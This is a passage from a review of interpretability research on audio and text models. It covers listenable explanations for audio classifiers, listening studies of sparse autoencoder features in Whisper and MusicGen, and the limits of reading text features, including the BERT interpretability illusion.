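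The ratings measure how well a method isolates a sound, which can differ from how well it explains a classifier. A program that extracted the dog's bark without using the classifier would score very well. If the classifier recognized dogs from the first few hundredths of a second of each bark, a correct explanation would be a series of clicks, and listeners would probably rate it poorly. Parekh and colleagues note that a classifier may use only part of a sound, and that an understandable explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

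### Learning which parts to keep

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, do without fixed components. Their method, L-MAC, trains a network to produce a mask M for the spectrogram, with values near 1 for cells to keep and near 0 for cells to remove. Training minimizes

λ₁ L(f(M × X), y) − λ₂ L(f((1 − M) × X), y) + R(M)

where f is the classifier, y is its answer for the full recording, and L is a loss that is small when the classifier confidently gives that answer. The first term favors masks that keep enough for the classifier to repeat its answer. The second favors masks that leave no evidence for the answer in the rest of the recording. Keeping everything would satisfy both, so R(M) penalizes large masks. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the first two terms.

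Playing an explanation back to the classifier checks whether the evidence is still there. With mixtures of two sounds, the classifier gave its original answer for 81% of L-MAC's explanations, compared with 35% for Parekh and colleagues' method. With single sounds in background noise, the figures were 42% and at most 15%. More than half of L-MAC's explanations for the noisy recordings therefore failed this check, and if a listener couldn't guess the answer from one of those, their hearing might not be the reason.

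Paissan and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate nine recordings. They used the same question as Parekh and colleagues and told participants to pay attention to sound quality. Four recordings were examples from the earlier method's website, and five were new mixtures. Some versions of L-MAC had an extra stage of training that penalizes differences between the explanation and the original sound. The table shows average ratings out of 100 and two checks of faithfulness on a larger set of mixtures.

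| Method | Rating, website examples | Rating, new mixtures | Classifier repeats its answer | Classifier becomes more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% | 61% |
| L-MAC, tuned for sound | 59.8 | 66.7 | 70% | 38% |
| L-MAC, tuned on fewer recordings | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% | 46% |
| Parekh and colleagues' method | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% | 5% |

Tuning raised the ratings and lowered both measures of faithfulness. The differences in ratings are small and, with only 15 people, could be due to chance, but they are what we would expect because tuning pulls the explanation toward the original sound, which is more pleasant to hear than scattered fragments of it. A developer who chose the version listeners liked best would therefore choose one of the less faithful ones.

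### Forty people guess the model's answer

A better test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model does. In the 2023 version of their paper, Becker et al. asked 40 of their colleagues to guess a digit classifier's answers for 20 recordings. The study used four formats, including the plain recording, visual explanations and audible ones.

When the classifier was right, people did better with the plain recording than with the audible explanation. This is only weak evidence against the explanation. If the classifier correctly identifies a spoken "nine", anyone who hears "nine" already knows the classifier's answer, and silencing parts of the word can only make the word harder to recognize.

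The classifier's mistakes are more informative. If it labels a spoken "nine" as "five", the plain recording is misleading, because a person who hears "nine" will guess "nine". The two words share a vowel, so an explanation that kept the vowel and removed both "n" sounds might lead a listener to guess "five".

The researchers scored the guesses with two measures that correct for lucky guessing. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, defines them as

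informedness = recall + inverse recall − 1

markedness = precision + inverse precision − 1

For the digit "five", recall is the share of the classifier's "fives" that the listener also calls "five", and inverse recall is the share of the classifier's other answers that the listener also labels as a digit other than "five". Precision is the share of the listener's "fives" that the classifier also called "five", and inverse precision is the share of the listener's other guesses for which the classifier also chose a digit other than "five". Informedness combines the two recall measures, so its shares are taken from the classifier's answers, while markedness combines the two precision measures, whose shares are taken from the listener's guesses.

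Suppose the classifier answers "five" for 20 of 100 recordings. A listener guesses "five" for 30, and 12 of those guesses match the classifier's answer. Recall is 12/20 = 0.60 and inverse recall is 62/80 = 0.775, so informedness is about 0.38. Precision is 12/30 = 0.40 and inverse precision is 62/70 = 0.89, so markedness is about 0.29. A listener who never guessed "five" would be right about whether the classifier answered "five" for 80% of the recordings, but their informedness would be zero.

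When the classifier was wrong, audible explanations beat visual ones, but they reached an informedness of only 0.12 and a markedness of 0.10. Powers interprets informedness as the probability that a guess is informed rather than due to chance. Listeners who knew the answer 12% of the time and otherwise picked one of the ten digits at random would be right about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for pure guessing. For a single digit, the correlation between the guesses and the answers equals the square root of the product of the two measures, so values of 0.12 and 0.10 would give a correlation of 0.11.

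Even this small benefit might not come from the explanation's content. When the classifier is wrong, the digit actually spoken is always the wrong guess for what it predicted. Anything that makes the word harder to recognize will stop some people from choosing that digit, which could improve their scores. Playing recordings with the same amount removed at random would show how much of the benefit comes from making the word harder to recognize. The result also rests on fewer than 20 recordings, because the classifier got some of the 20 right.

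Listening probably has an advantage over looking in this task, because almost everyone can recognize a spoken digit but few people can read one from a spectrogram. Trained phoneticians might do better with the visual explanations. The study is therefore good evidence about which format suits ordinary users, but weaker evidence about which can convey more.

The limits of memory and naming found in psychoacoustic experiments also don't easily explain the low scores. The recordings the networks receive last one second, the ten possible answers are familiar words, and listeners don't have to compare clips. The relevance maps may have been wrong, multiplication may have distorted the sound, or the classifier may have used patterns that don't resemble any digit to a person. Playing the audible explanations to the classifier would help separate these possibilities. If it still answered "five" and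 people didn't, the sound would still contain evidence that the classifier can use but people can't.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility* (2023) deliberately changed recordings and images in ways that altered a classifier's answer. The researchers therefore knew which parts had caused the new answer, but the explanation methods they tested often failed to find them.

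Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, tested heat maps for a model that detects machine faults from sound. They argue that spectrograms suit this job because the users are mostly technical. They divided the spectrogram into five frequency bands, removed one band at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. A faithful map should give the most relevance to the bands whose removal changes the output most.

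They measured the agreement as a rank correlation. A map that swapped two neighboring bands but otherwise ordered all five correctly would score 0.9. Across 14 types of machine, occlusion averaged 0.88, Grad-CAM 0.54, integrated gradients 0.53 and SmoothGrad 0.40. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion had an advantage, because it covers small patches and records how the output changes, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. The other three methods rely on gradients, which show how the output responds to very small changes in the input or in a layer's activity. Grad-CAM was especially erratic, with a correlation of 0.92 for a toy car and −0.25 for a toy train.

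A viewer would have had trouble telling the good maps from the bad ones. All four methods mostly highlighted low and middle frequencies, where these machines are usually loudest, so all of them looked reasonable. Making the maps audible wouldn't solve this, since a listener would also expect to hear the loudest parts of a machine's sound.

Explanations of speech models can also vary between copies of the same model. For *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues trained wav2vec2 nine times on each of several tasks, changing only the random starting point. The copies were at least 99% accurate and nearly always gave the same answers. For each pair of copies, the researchers took the 20% of a recording rated most relevant in each explanation and measured the overlap. Unrelated explanations would share about 20% of these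 parts.

Most combinations of task and method scored below 60%, and integrated gradients, the most reliable method, did not exceed 50% for most tasks. Averaging the relevance over whole words didn't help. Silencing one word at a time and measuring the effect gave much higher agreement, but only on tasks that depend on particular words, such as identifying what a spoken command asks for. Agreement stayed low for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender.

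Low agreement doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. A speaker's identity can be heard throughout a sentence, so two copies could rely on different moments and both be right. Shen and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low agreement on those tasks. But low agreement does mean that a listener who hears an explanation from one copy may learn little about another that behaves almost identically.

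Some models also rely on cues that people wouldn't think to listen for. *Visual and Aural Explanations for Transformer-Based Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents ways to see and hear which parts of a recording lead a model to classify a voice as fake. When the researchers tested detectors on fakes from a different dataset, the most accurate detectors often attended to unintuitive or non-semantic features. A faithful explanation of such a detector might be a faint hiss between two words, which listeners would probably rate far below a clear fragment of speech. They could still test whether the hiss matters by adding it to a genuine recording. If the detector then classified that recording as fake, they would have found a real cue, much as Becker and colleagues did when they changed the pitch of the voices.

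## What do people hear in the sparse features of speech and music models?

An audible relevance map explains a single answer, such as why a classifier labeled a recording "five", and that answer usually depends on many features at once. Some researchers have instead listened to individual features. This work began with a speech recognizer in 2023, and since 2025 several groups have trained SAEs on speech and music models. Listeners can often name a sound shared by the clips that activate a feature most strongly, but very few studies have checked whether the feature responds to that sound.

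### Naming Whisper's neurons by ear

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has an encoder that turns a recording into internal activity and a decoder that writes the transcript. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) ran 10,000 two-second clips through the encoder of a small, 39-million-parameter version and collected the clips that activated each neuron most. EllenaR then amplified the audio around the moment of strongest activation, so the relevant sound stood out but its surroundings stayed audible.

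EllenaR could name a sound for 40 of the first 50 neurons in one layer. Most were phonemes such as "m" and "th", though two neurons responded to white noise. EllenaR heard nothing meaningful in the first two of the encoder's four layers and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns that people don't recognize as sounds. Such features would clearly show a limit of human hearing. But features with no coherent pattern would have sounded just as meaningless, and EllenaR did not test which kind these were.

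Playing only the most strongly activating clips made some neurons seem simpler than they were. When EllenaR listened to clips with weaker activation, neurons that had seemed to respond to one phoneme turned out to respond to others too. Similarly, with images, people who had seen a unit's most extreme examples did much worse on milder ones.

In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov repeated the work with a display that marks the moment of strongest activation on a spectrogram, and disagreed about one of these neurons. The clips that activated it less strongly contained "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr". Sadov thought all of these sound somewhat like "j", so the neuron might represent "j" with varying certainty instead of several unrelated sounds. The two listeners seem to have heard much the same thing but interpreted it differently, so sharper hearing would not settle the question. Playing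 the model synthetic sounds spaced evenly between "j" and "s" might settle it, because the activation should fall smoothly if Sadov is right.

Sadov also found that the neuron for "m" responds to "m" with both its strongest positive and its strongest negative values. Someone who played only the clips with the highest positive values would label the neuron correctly but miss its negative responses.

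Some of the features Sadov found with SAEs are not sounds. One responds to the boundary between two words, even when there is no silence there. Another, in the largest version of Whisper, responds to gaps where a writer would put a comma, and multiplying its activation by 100 filled a transcript with commas. Listeners to that feature's clips hear different words each time, with little in common except a gap between two of them. The mark on the spectrogram draws attention to the gap, and the extra commas support the label with evidence that doesn't depend on hearing.

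### Choosing a clip when a token lasts 20 milliseconds

An SAE gives a feature's activation on each token, the short stretch of sound a model processes as one unit. In MusicGen, a music generator from Meta, a token lasts about 20 milliseconds, too short for a person to recognize anything. Researchers therefore have to decide how much sound to play and how to rank whole recordings.

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) cut a one-second clip around each peak in a feature's activation, which suits phonemes and laughter. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) averaged each MusicGen feature's activation over a whole track and took the ten tracks with the highest averages. A ten-second track has about 500 tokens, so a feature that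 is active for half a second occupies about 25 of them. The listener hears all ten seconds without being told when the feature was active.

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, argue that a high average can come from one brief burst, which may not be a complete sound. They score each clip as

r = μ × c

where μ is the feature's mean activation over all the tokens and c is its coverage, the share of tokens on which it is active at all. Suppose two clips have 100 tokens each. In clip A the feature responds strongly to a single bark, and in clip B it responds weakly to a long stretch of noise.

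| | Active tokens | Activation when active | Mean (μ) | Coverage (c) | Score (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 5 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clip B | 60 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Clip A has the higher peak and the higher mean, but clip B has seven times the score. The mean is the activation when active multiplied by coverage, c, so coverage enters the score twice. The bark would need an activation above 144 to outrank the noise. Doubling a clip's length by adding silence halves both μ and c, which cuts the score to a quarter.

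This scoring suits rain or a steady engine, but for a door slam it could rank long, faint responses above the clearest example. It still worked better overall in Faisal and colleagues' automatic evaluation. They generated a name for each feature from its top clips and compared the names with the labels of a collection of everyday sounds. The F1 score, which combines how many names were right with how many labels they matched, was 0.60 for the product, 0.45 for coverage alone and 0.42 for the mean alone. They did not test short clips centered on the peak.

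### Eighteen hours to hear one SAE's features once

Singh and colleagues trained SAEs on five layers in each of two sizes of MusicGen, using about 160,000 music clips, most about ten seconds long. They kept features that were active at some point in 1% to 25% of the clips. The lower limit removes features too rare to judge. The upper limit removes features so common that they may mix several patterns, but it would also remove a feature for something that most music has, such as a steady beat. The filter left 4,697 features. Half came from a single SAE on an early layer of the larger model, and only 170 came from the smaller model.

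To show why people could not label all the features, Singh and colleagues estimated how long listening would take. An SAE 32 times as wide as a 2,048-dimension layer has 65,536 features. If 1% are usable, about 655 remain. Playing ten ten-second clips takes 100 seconds per feature, so playing every clip once takes 65,500 seconds, or 18.2 hours, not counting time to think.

By the same calculation, the 2,344 features kept by the SAE on the early layer would take 65 hours to listen to, and all 4,697 features would take 130. Since people forget the details of a sound while they listen to others, they might also need to hear the clips in pairs. Ten clips make 45 pairs, so each feature would require 90 playings and take 15 minutes, and the 655 features would take 164 hours. One-second clips would reduce the 18.2 hours to 1.8, but a second is too short to show a chord progression. Even a listener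 with perfect hearing and memory would need time to play the clips one after another, because nobody can take in ten recordings at once.

Singh and colleagues therefore automated the labeling in two ways. They gave each feature's ten clips to Gemini, Google's multimodal model, which generated a free-form label. They also ran the clips through Essentia, a set of music classifiers that assign tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments.

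### Confident listeners, but no right answers

Eighty people judged the labels, 40 for each method. For each of ten features, a participant heard three clips, chose which of five labels best described what the clips had in common, and rated their confidence in that label on a five-point scale. Average confidence was 3.96 for the classifier tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels.

These ratings don't show that the labels are right. Every option was a candidate label for the feature, so the study had no wrong answers and couldn't measure accuracy. Each method was tested on 400 features with 400 judgments, apparently one listener per feature, so the study couldn't measure agreement between listeners either. The instructions also told participants that the sounds shared a pattern. Tags from a fixed list tend to be broad, and listeners can easily feel sure that three clips are all "electronic". Confidence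 was also a poor guide with images.

In a smaller experiment that did have right answers, Singh and colleagues *steered* MusicGen by adding a feature's direction to the model's activity while it generated music. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. In each set, they compared an example of the feature with three generated pieces: one steered with the feature, one steered by the same amount in a random direction, and one not steered. They matched the example to the piece steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, and to each of the others 17 times.

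People could therefore hear what many of these features do to the music. But the sets came from the 50 features that were easiest to steer according to an automatic measure. Across six SAEs, steering brought the music closer to a feature's examples for only 15% to 35% of the features tested. A listener can also match two pieces because both have heavy drums, without knowing whether the feature represents drums, a rhythm or a genre.

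### Patterns that music theory has no word for

Singh and colleagues named some features themselves after listening to them. Several matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums and baroque harpsichord. Others were coherent but had no established term, and the researchers called these "electronic beeps and boops", "single instrument, single note", "oscillating bell-like timbres" and "romantic poppy MIDI piano".

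In these cases the researchers easily heard what the clips had in common but had no existing term for it, so they had to invent a phrase. The list can't show how often people fail to hear a pattern, because it includes only patterns that someone heard.

The invented names also differ in how useful they are. A colleague could easily sort new clips with "single instrument, single note", but would probably struggle with "romantic poppy MIDI piano". Singh and colleagues suspect that the piano feature responds to rigid timing and a narrow range of loudness, which are common in music played by a computer. That description is easier to test, because a researcher could move every note in a pianist's recording onto an exact beat and see whether the activation rises.

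### Experts who liked the names

*AR&D* studies Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input. Before naming features, Faisal and colleagues selected the 5,000 most coherent ones. They measured coherence with CLAP, a model that represents sounds and text in a shared space, as CLIP does for images and text. A feature scores well if its four top clips are similar to one another and its four bottom clips are not. One model then captioned the top clips, and another summarized what the captions had in common.

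Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, wrote their own descriptions, and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names the researchers produced from the model's raw neurons, without an SAE.

This is good evidence that people can hear something in common in the top clips of these features and that an automatic name can capture it. It provides little information about the features that the filter removed, which are the most likely to puzzle a listener. The filter may also have removed features whose clips a person would find coherent, if CLAP does not represent the quality those clips share. The experts heard only the clips used to generate the names, so a name that was too broad could still score 5.

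Raw neurons are also a weak baseline, since many respond to several unrelated things. Faisal and colleagues could have compared their feature names with those from a partly random SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, almost as high as the 0.90 of fully trained ones.

### One vowel spread over a thousand features

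In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 6,144 features on every layer of Whisper's encoder and of HuBERT, a model trained on unlabeled speech. They first tested whether training from a different random starting point produces the same features. They counted two features as the same if both were active in a large enough share of the moments when at least one was.

More than half of the features recurred, according to their summary, but the share varied widely by layer. In HuBERT, it ranged from 7% in the first layer to 70% in the tenth. Where the share is low, a person could spend hours labeling features, most of which would be missing from a second SAE for the same model. Very few features appeared in both models. In HuBERT's last layer, only 180 of 6,144 matched one of Whisper's.

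Aparin and colleagues then tested how widely a sound is spread across features by removing them, starting with those that best distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels. They had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%, to erase "A" almost completely. The other vowels stayed recognizable until more than 27% were removed. Removing features can therefore erase one vowel and leave the others, but that vowel is spread across many features. The researchers note that in text models, removing a few dozen features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender. If a listener labels one of these speech features "A", the label may be correct but cover only a small part of how the model represents that vowel.

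They also searched for single features that detect labeled sounds. They found some for laughter, sighs and sneezes, and one for whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, but none that worked reliably for breathing or animal sounds. When they joined a feature's active moments into two-second clips for a captioning model to describe, the captions often missed the details of speech. For example, the model captioned a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". A human listener would probably have done better, since "ba" is easy to hear and write down.

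In the most practical result, Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's tendency to detect speech in recordings that have none, without needing to know what the features sound like. They used a simple classifier to find the 100 features most closely linked to this mistake, then adjusted them all while the model ran. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of the recordings, while the share of words that Whisper got wrong in real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the adjustment nearly eliminated false detections but also made 98% of the words wrong.

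In a follow-up paper, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced a similar error from 73% to 14% in a small version of Whisper and from 87% to 27% in a large one. A classifier again selected the features.

### Features that predict well but mean little

An SAE or a similar network can capture a model's activity accurately even if its features make no sense to people. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on seven audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but use a few active features to predict the activity of the next layer. The best predictions explained 99.8% of the variation in that layer. Yet in one version of Whisper, the researchers found no connections between layers that were specific to a single class of sound.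 Across all the pairs of layers they examined, how well a transcoder predicted the next layer correlated only weakly (0.12) with how specific its features were.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a listener who hears no common element in a feature's clips has missed one, because the feature may mix several sounds. But Batra and colleagues' measure depends on the classes they used. If the classes were sources such as dogs and sirens, it might count a feature for "th" as unspecific, even though EllenaR could name such a sound at once.

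The encoders also differed greatly in how widely they spread the evidence for a label. CLAP concentrated it in about eight SAE features on average, while speech models used larger and more mixed sets. This is consistent with the thousand features behind one vowel and suggests that listening feature by feature will be more informative in some models than in others. When Batra and colleagues degraded the recordings with noise, the same version of Whisper kept roughly the same direction of overall activity, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped responding. A label that someone wrote after hearing clean clips might therefore not apply to noisy ones.

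### Measurements and labels instead of listening

Researchers can connect a feature to properties that a program can measure, instead of naming it by ear. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) did this for models that compress audio. They divided pitch into 66 notes, and loudness and timbre into 20 levels each. A linear classifier then predicted the note or level from the sparse autoencoder's features. Each feature adds its activation times a learned weight to the score of each note, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for middle C adds 3 to that note's score. The weights show which features push the prediction toward which notes.

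The classifier identified the right note 75% to 87% of the time. It identified the right loudness level 17% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, and the right timbre level 17% to 46% of the time. Random guessing among the 20 levels would be right 5% of the time. A miss by one level counts as a complete error, so these scores may understate how much information the features carry.

The method measures pitch precisely, whereas most people can't name a note they hear alone. But it describes a sound with only three numbers, and the one for timbre is the average frequency, weighted by energy. A violin and a trumpet can have the same average and still sound quite different. The accuracy is also measured for all the features together, so it could be high even if no single feature had a clear meaning.

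Musical structure can reduce the number of features that people have to interpret. Raising a C major chord by a semitone (the smallest step on a piano) gives C-sharp major, and after 12 steps the chord is C major again. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, trained three SAEs together on copies of the same music, each a semitone higher than the last, and made all three use the same numbered features at each moment. Each numbered feature then tends to represent the same thing in all three SAEs, but a semitone higher in each successive one. They could then match each raised feature to the closest feature in a single SAE and link the features into rings of 12. Someone who identifies one member of a ring as C major can label the other 11 by counting semitones. The method doesn't help with rhythm or instruments, which stay the same when the pitch changes.

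One ring of features in a model called MuQ showed a previously unreported pattern. In a song in B-flat major, one feature in the ring was active when the chord was built on E-flat, the fourth note of the scale. In songs in other major keys, a different feature in the ring was active on the chord built on that key's fourth note. Lin and Xia found this by looking at a plot of the activations beside the chord names. To notice the pattern by ear, a listener would have had to recognize both the chord and the key. To most people, the clips would probably have sounded like ordinary chords.

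Dataset labels are another substitute for listening, but they can hide what sounds have in common. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) used labels to find neurons that respond to particular kinds of sound in two datasets. The neurons for "cough" in one dataset overlapped more with those for "dog" in the other than with those for "coughing". The neurons for "train" overlapped with those for "wind", probably because recordings of trains often contain wind. Someone who played a cough and a bark might hear that both are short, rough bursts, which the labels don't show.

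### Which claims rest on human ears

The table separates what people heard in these studies from what programs measured.

| Study | Who listened | What programs measured |
|---|---|---|
| EllenaR | EllenaR, who named 40 of 50 neurons | Which clips activated each neuron most |
| Singh and colleagues | 80 people chose labels and 10 matched steered music | How well labels fit the clips, and which features could be steered |
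| Faisal and colleagues | Experts rated the names of 50 concepts | Coherence, and the match between names and dataset labels |
| Aparin and colleagues, *AudioSAE* | The researchers inspected the strongest clips | Stability, removal of vowels and false speech detections |
| Koriagin and colleagues | The researchers inspected some features | Accuracy of labels, and the effects of steering on speech |
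| Paek and colleagues | No listening test | Pitch, loudness and timbre |
| Lin and Xia | No listening test | Rings of features, and recognition of chords and keys |

None of these studies asked listeners to use a label to pick out new recordings that activate a feature. Koriagin and colleagues gave that task to Gemini. Gemini labeled each feature from the five examples that activated it most strongly, then rated how well the feature's own weaker examples and examples from other features fit the label. For features that respond to text, the feature's own example got a higher rating than an unrelated one 92% of the time. For features that respond to speech, it did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

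The same Gemini model wrote and judged the labels, and Koriagin and colleagues say that human evaluation is needed. People could do the task with the same one-second clips. If they scored much higher than 65% with Gemini's labels, the weakness would be in Gemini's audio processing. If they scored low with those labels but high with their own, the labels would be the problem. If they scored low with both, the cause could be their hearing or the features themselves, and replaying the clips side by side would help show which.

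## Are text features easier to interpret because people can read them?

Text stays on the screen like a photograph, and most people can read it without special training, so text features are more convenient to study than audio features. People also do fairly well at recognizing what activates them. But people who can read the examples can still misinterpret the feature. In one well-known failure, readers understood every sentence and found clear patterns, but the patterns changed when the researchers switched to another collection of text.

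### Highlighted words and promoted words

A typical display for a text feature lists the passages that activate it most and highlights the activating tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. Many displays also list the output words that the feature makes more or less likely, as in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026). A language model gives a score to every word it could produce next. In simplified form, a feature adds

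a × (d · u)

to a word's score, where a is the feature's activation, d is its direction and u is the model's output vector for that word. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and a is 5. A word with the output vector (2, 1) gains 10 points, and one with (−1, 0) loses 3. The formula ignores what later layers do, so it works best for features near the model's output.

The words a feature promotes can explain it when the highlighted words have nothing in common. This happens with features that prepare the model to output a particular word, because that word can follow many others. For this reason, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) also showed people the three most likely next tokens in *ADAPT*. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describes a feature that had seemed never to activate. The words it promoted suggested it was about gaming, and the researchers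 used that description to activate it.

Text also makes it easy to test a guess about what a feature represents. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Neuronpedia, a tool that shows how strongly a feature responds to text the user types in.

### Reading is slower than looking

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used passages of 32 tokens, or about 24 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, nine passages take 54 seconds to read, whereas nine half-second sounds take 4.5 seconds to play. The advantage of text is that readers can return to any passage without having to remember it, and can skip to the highlighted words.

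The highlighting shows where a feature was active, but the text that caused the activation may be elsewhere. A feature for river banks might be active on "bank" because "river" appeared two sentences earlier. The reader then has to search the unhighlighted text for the cause, and won't find it if the display cuts the passage too short.

In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) looked for the tokens that caused neurons to activate in Pythia-12B, an openly available language model. They tried 32 replacements for each token and measured how far a neuron's activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens of the text, while one in layer 17 depended more on earlier tokens.

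Other features are active over long stretches of text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a French-language feature as an example, which can be active throughout a paragraph. Highlighting nearly every word doesn't help the reader, although the language is obvious here without the highlighting.

### How well people recognize text features

Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model. For each question, they saw five passages, four of which activated the feature about equally strongly, and had to pick out the fifth. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

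The 65% average covers the whole range of activations, so the participants recognized more than each feature's most extreme cases. They also didn't have to describe what the passages shared, so the score doesn't depend on vocabulary. But they were experts, and the display may have helped them, because the highlighted words in the passage that didn't activate the feature were chosen at random, and an odd selection could have revealed the answer.

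These scores look somewhat better than those for images. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, 78% becomes 72.5, while the 80% that people scored with photographs in the nine-model study becomes 60. However, the image study tested ordinary participants on single units instead of SAE features, so the difference may have little to do with text.

In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read written descriptions of 50 features and, for each feature, picked which of two new texts activated it. One text activated the feature strongly, and the other had a similar meaning but didn't activate it at all. With descriptions from the best method, they were right for an average of 43.67 features, or 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The audio studies lacked this kind of test, but this one had only three participants and no weakly activating texts.

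In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts a harder task. The experts read descriptions of GPT-2 features and, for each feature, wrote three phrases meant to activate it and one near miss meant not to. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation. If the phrases reached 2, 7 and 9 and the near miss reached 1, the score would be 8.

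The researchers compared ordinary descriptions with a notation that can specify exact text, any form of a word, or any member of a category. People did at least as well with the notation for 9 of the 12 features. One feature responded to "expected to", but its ordinary description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. This led a participant to write a sentence intended as a near miss, which mentioned the phrase without indicating anticipation, but it activated the feature strongly.

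Short descriptions could mislead people too. When the notation said only "days of the week", many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The ordinary description led them to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly. In both cases, people could read the description, but it included too much or too little. Boggust and colleagues chose features whose descriptions were accurate, so people would probably make more mistakes with typical features.

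### One neuron with three apparent meanings

A description can also be wrong because of the text it was based on. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. When they used questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date. With novels, the top sentences were about characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

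Pairs of annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, those with the highest activations for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those picked at random. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

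The illusion arises partly because BERT represents similar sentences as nearby points. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning. Each collection also covers a different part of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one collection to another.

Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8). In a collection of questions, those about songs are near the point (5, 0) and have activations of about 3.0, while the rest are near (2, 1) and have activations of about 2.0. The ten questions with the highest activations are therefore all about songs. In an encyclopedia, sentences with dates are near (0, 4) and have activations of about 3.2, while the rest are near (1, 1) and have activations of about 1.4, so the top ten all contain dates. A person who reads either list will find a clear pattern, but the direction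 represents neither songs nor dates.

Merging the collections wouldn't solve the problem, because the sentences with dates would fill the top of the list and hide those about songs. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped only 38% of the time, so in most cases one collection would have kept the other off a merged list. A researcher needs a separate list for each collection, and examples of weaker activations as well.

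Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the annotators imagined some of the patterns.

Some neurons did follow the same trend in all four collections. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in every collection as the neuron's activation increased. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in a single collection, but far fewer would show it in all four.

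The neuron activations in this study summarized whole sentences, so the annotators had no highlighted words to guide them. SAE features and highlighting may reduce the problem, but researchers would have to compare several collections to find out. The annotators could see every sentence, and sharper senses would have shown them the same misleading pattern, so perceptual limits did not cause the mistake.

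### Writing text that activates a feature

Synthesizing text can reveal what activates a feature beyond the examples in a collection, as feature visualization does for images. But a program can't change a word gradually, the way it can make a pixel slightly redder. It can move the numbers that represent "dog" slightly toward those for "wolf", but the result usually falls between real words, and replacing it with the nearest real word can lose much of the activation.

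A common workaround is to estimate how much each possible replacement would help:

gain ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the vectors for the old and new tokens, and g measures how the activation responds to tiny changes at that position. Swapping a token is a large change, so the estimate can be badly wrong. The program therefore tests some of the top-ranked swaps, keeps the best, and repeats. When Cardoso and colleagues checked the estimates, higher-ranked swaps were only slightly more likely to help, but they produced more of the largest gains.

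The result is usually gibberish, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish and the program has no reason to avoid them. Thompson and colleagues added a penalty and maximized

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation on text t and H(t) measures how surprising a language model finds each token, on average. Ordinary texts of 12 tokens score about 3.7 on H, and few score above 6. The program keeps eight texts at a time, each with a different weight λ, so the researcher can choose between fluent texts and strongly activating ones.

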